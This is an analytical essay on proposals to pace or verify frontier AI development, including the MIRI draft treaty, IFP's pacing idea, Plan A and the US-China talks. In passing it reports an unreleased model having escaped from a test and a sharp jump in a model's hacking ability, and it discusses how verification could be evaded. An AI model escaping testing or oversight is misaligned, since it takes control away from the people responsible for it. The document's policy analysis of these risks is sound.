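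Governments could also misuse a system for tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than the tracking system would. This argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is likely soon. For anyone else, the agreement would bring definite harm from surveillance in return for a speculative benefit.

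The categories are vague as well. The draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and a better way of selecting data for a medical model might also improve a general one. The technical body would answer researchers' questions and revise the boundaries. In urgent cases its director could change them immediately for 30 days. These revisions might prevent a long legal dispute like the one the United States had over the ABM Treaty, but a researcher could start a lawful project in January and find it forbidden in March. Many researchers would probably avoid anything near the boundary, so the rule would stop more work than it was meant to.

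Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. However, Biopreparat was a large project and stayed hidden for about fifteen years until a defector exposed it. AI researchers may be more willing to expose secret work if they fear what they are building, and in July 2026 more than a thousand of them publicly asked for the means to slow AI development.

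### The proposal to pace AI research

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

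Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but would lose by slowing down alone. On 4 June, Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

The statement did not define "pacing", and IFP has tried to turn the idea into a policy. Its proposal covers automated research, in which AI models write the code and choose and run the experiments. The government and the companies would agree in advance which of these activities could cause severe harm, and set thresholds. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power out of that research. It could use them instead to serve customers, build applications, make models safer, or help society withstand attacks and accidents.

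IFP does not think the evidence justifies this yet. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines first. Even under pacing, AI could improve much faster than it does now. The aim is to keep jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking ability from arriving every week or even every day.

Pacing would therefore be far more permissive than the MIRI draft, which would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades. Pacing is also nearly the opposite of an agreement that restricts deployment but not research, because a company could comply by deploying more.

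### What a verifier would have to measure

A company with 100,000 chips might use 30,000 to train models, 40,000 to run AI agents that do research, 25,000 to serve customers and 5,000 for safety work. Suppose it crosses a threshold that requires it to move 20,000 chips from the research agents to customers. Both kinds of work are inference, so a verifier could not tell them apart with a power meter and would have to find out whom each request served and for what purpose.

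IFP lists information it wants companies to publish, mainly to help outsiders understand automated research. A verifier could use much of this information, but a company could distort it.

| Measurement | What it would help to show | How a company might distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training, other research and customers | Whether chips really moved | Count a research subsidiary as a customer |
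| Share of computing for experiments designed by AI | How far research is automated | Have staff formally approve the AI's designs |
| How often people review the models' work | Whether anyone is still overseeing it | Count reviews that last a few seconds |
| Gap between internal and public models | Whether the company is keeping a much stronger model to itself | Leave the best internal model out of the tests |
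| Speed of improvement | Whether research is accelerating | Choose tests that understate progress |

Safety research would be especially hard to classify. Researchers who study how to make models follow instructions also train and test them, and a model that follows instructions better is usually more useful. A company could run much the same experiments as before and call them safety work.

IFP suggests an "AI inspector" for questions like these. A model trusted by both sides would read the company's confidential records, report only whether the company had kept to the agreement, and then have its memory of them erased. This would expose much less than letting foreign inspectors read the records. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and that the records were complete.

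Within one country, the threat of legal action might already be enough to enforce pacing. Between countries, IFP thinks enforcement would currently require large-scale inspections or closing data centres, so pacing might become "a euphemism for pausing". By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. One of IFP's proposed remedies is a competition in which teams make mock agreements about how they will use small clusters of chips. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one.

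### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence until 2040, though it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The project's forecasters call the scenario "Plan A" because they recommend it, not because they predict it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that would let each country take time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners to get ahead.

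The two governments would begin by finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that most are in data centres too large to hide, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. By the plan's estimate, this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments would then move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", and each country could send auditors to inspect the other's sites. A separate Verification Supplement describes monitoring equipment for these sites, and the equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

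The missing 1.5% could still be a great deal of computing power. It would be 150,000 chips for every 10 million H100s in the world. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, 150,000 H100s in one place could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than two hours.

That would be a serious failure for a treaty that banned such training everywhere. It might matter less under Plan A if development continued at the licensed sites, because they would have about 65 times as many chips and a secret project would struggle to overtake them. But the secret project could still ignore the safety rules, and a discovery about algorithms might make up for some of its disadvantage in chips. The 98.5% estimate is also uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains.

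Planned Obsolescence argues for complete transparency about research, so that people could learn which work was dangerous and stop doing it. Transparency would make it easier to notice a project moving in a forbidden direction, but it would also give the results to anyone outside the agreement. The MIRI draft would instead keep dangerous discoveries secret.

### The talks between the United States and China

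None of these proposals is under negotiation. The US and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Their teams held talks on AI in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

President Xi visited Washington in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that on 26 September the US and China announced they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury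 Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

The incident channel could prevent misunderstandings, but it is not verification, because each government chooses what to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to use the channel because if, for example, an unreleased American model escaped from a test again, warning China would reveal something about what the model could do.

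Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

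The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend their countries' 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is another limit on use, and Bessent did not describe how to check it. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

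In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad aims into claims that someone can check. The paper has American, Chinese and European contributors. Nobody can verify a promise to develop AI responsibly, for example, but inspectors might verify that a particular data centre ran no training job above 10²² operations in a given month.

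Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say the methods vary in maturity. The paper commits neither government to anything, but it could save time if they ever wanted an agreement, because experts from both sides have worked through the same options.

### Would China cheat, and why would a leader join?

Sceptics of a treaty argue that China would sign it and carry on in secret. Many people in China are just as suspicious of the United States. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators think Washington sought the AI talks because it fears losing the race. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume the other is hiding chips. Their draft therefore lets both run independent checks and requires them to find existing chips instead of relying on voluntary declarations.

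That is a reasonable answer for large training runs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100 chips. But they think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find, and a small team could do research on algorithms with a cluster of that size. A government that expected its rival to cheat might therefore accept a limit on training but refuse one on research, even though better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit on training.

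The other objection is that the country in the lead has no reason to stop. Bessent has called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. America's lead in models is much shorter. IFP estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by around eight months, and Scher and colleagues think that if America paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A country with a short lead has less to lose by stopping, but it could also have a reason to hurry, especially if the first country to automate research would then pull further ahead.

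A made-up example shows how the decision depends on the danger. Suppose the leading country values a working agreement at 1, winning the race at W, losing it at 0 and a catastrophe at −D. If it has a probability p of winning, provided there is no catastrophe, and racing brings a probability c of catastrophe, racing is worth

(1 − c)pW − cD

Let p be 80%, W be 1.5 and D be 5. Assume also that if the rival cheats undetected, the leader gets 0.

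| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Value of racing | Highest chance of undetected cheating the leader could accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.14 | None, because racing is better even if nobody cheats |
| 5% | 0.89 | 11% |
| 10% | 0.58 | 42% |

Better verification would change the decision in the second row, but not in the first. A leader who thinks the danger is 1% would refuse even a perfectly verified treaty, unless they think the catastrophe would be much worse than assumed here. If D is 50, racing is worth only 0.69 at a danger of 1%, and the treaty becomes attractive again. Scher and colleagues, who are thinking of human extinction, would choose a far larger D. Much of their disagreement with the sceptics is therefore about how dangerous AI is, and inspections can't resolve that.

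Opinions about the danger may be changing. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, sees signs that the two countries are coming to agree that AI safety is important. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that researchers working on how to control AI most need time, which the two governments can help provide. IFP says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would support managing the pace of development.

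But some preparations for an agreement could make it harder to reach. IFP recommends tighter American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to gain leverage for managing the risks. Chinese commentators already expect more controls, and Asia Times reports a consensus in China that these will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If China made more of its own chips, inspectors would have fewer foreign sales records to trace chips with.

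Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends a more modest course, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country takes safety measures for its own benefit. These measures do not depend on the other country's compliance, so they could begin without verification. But they would not remove the pressure to race, because neither country could be sure that the other was slowing down.
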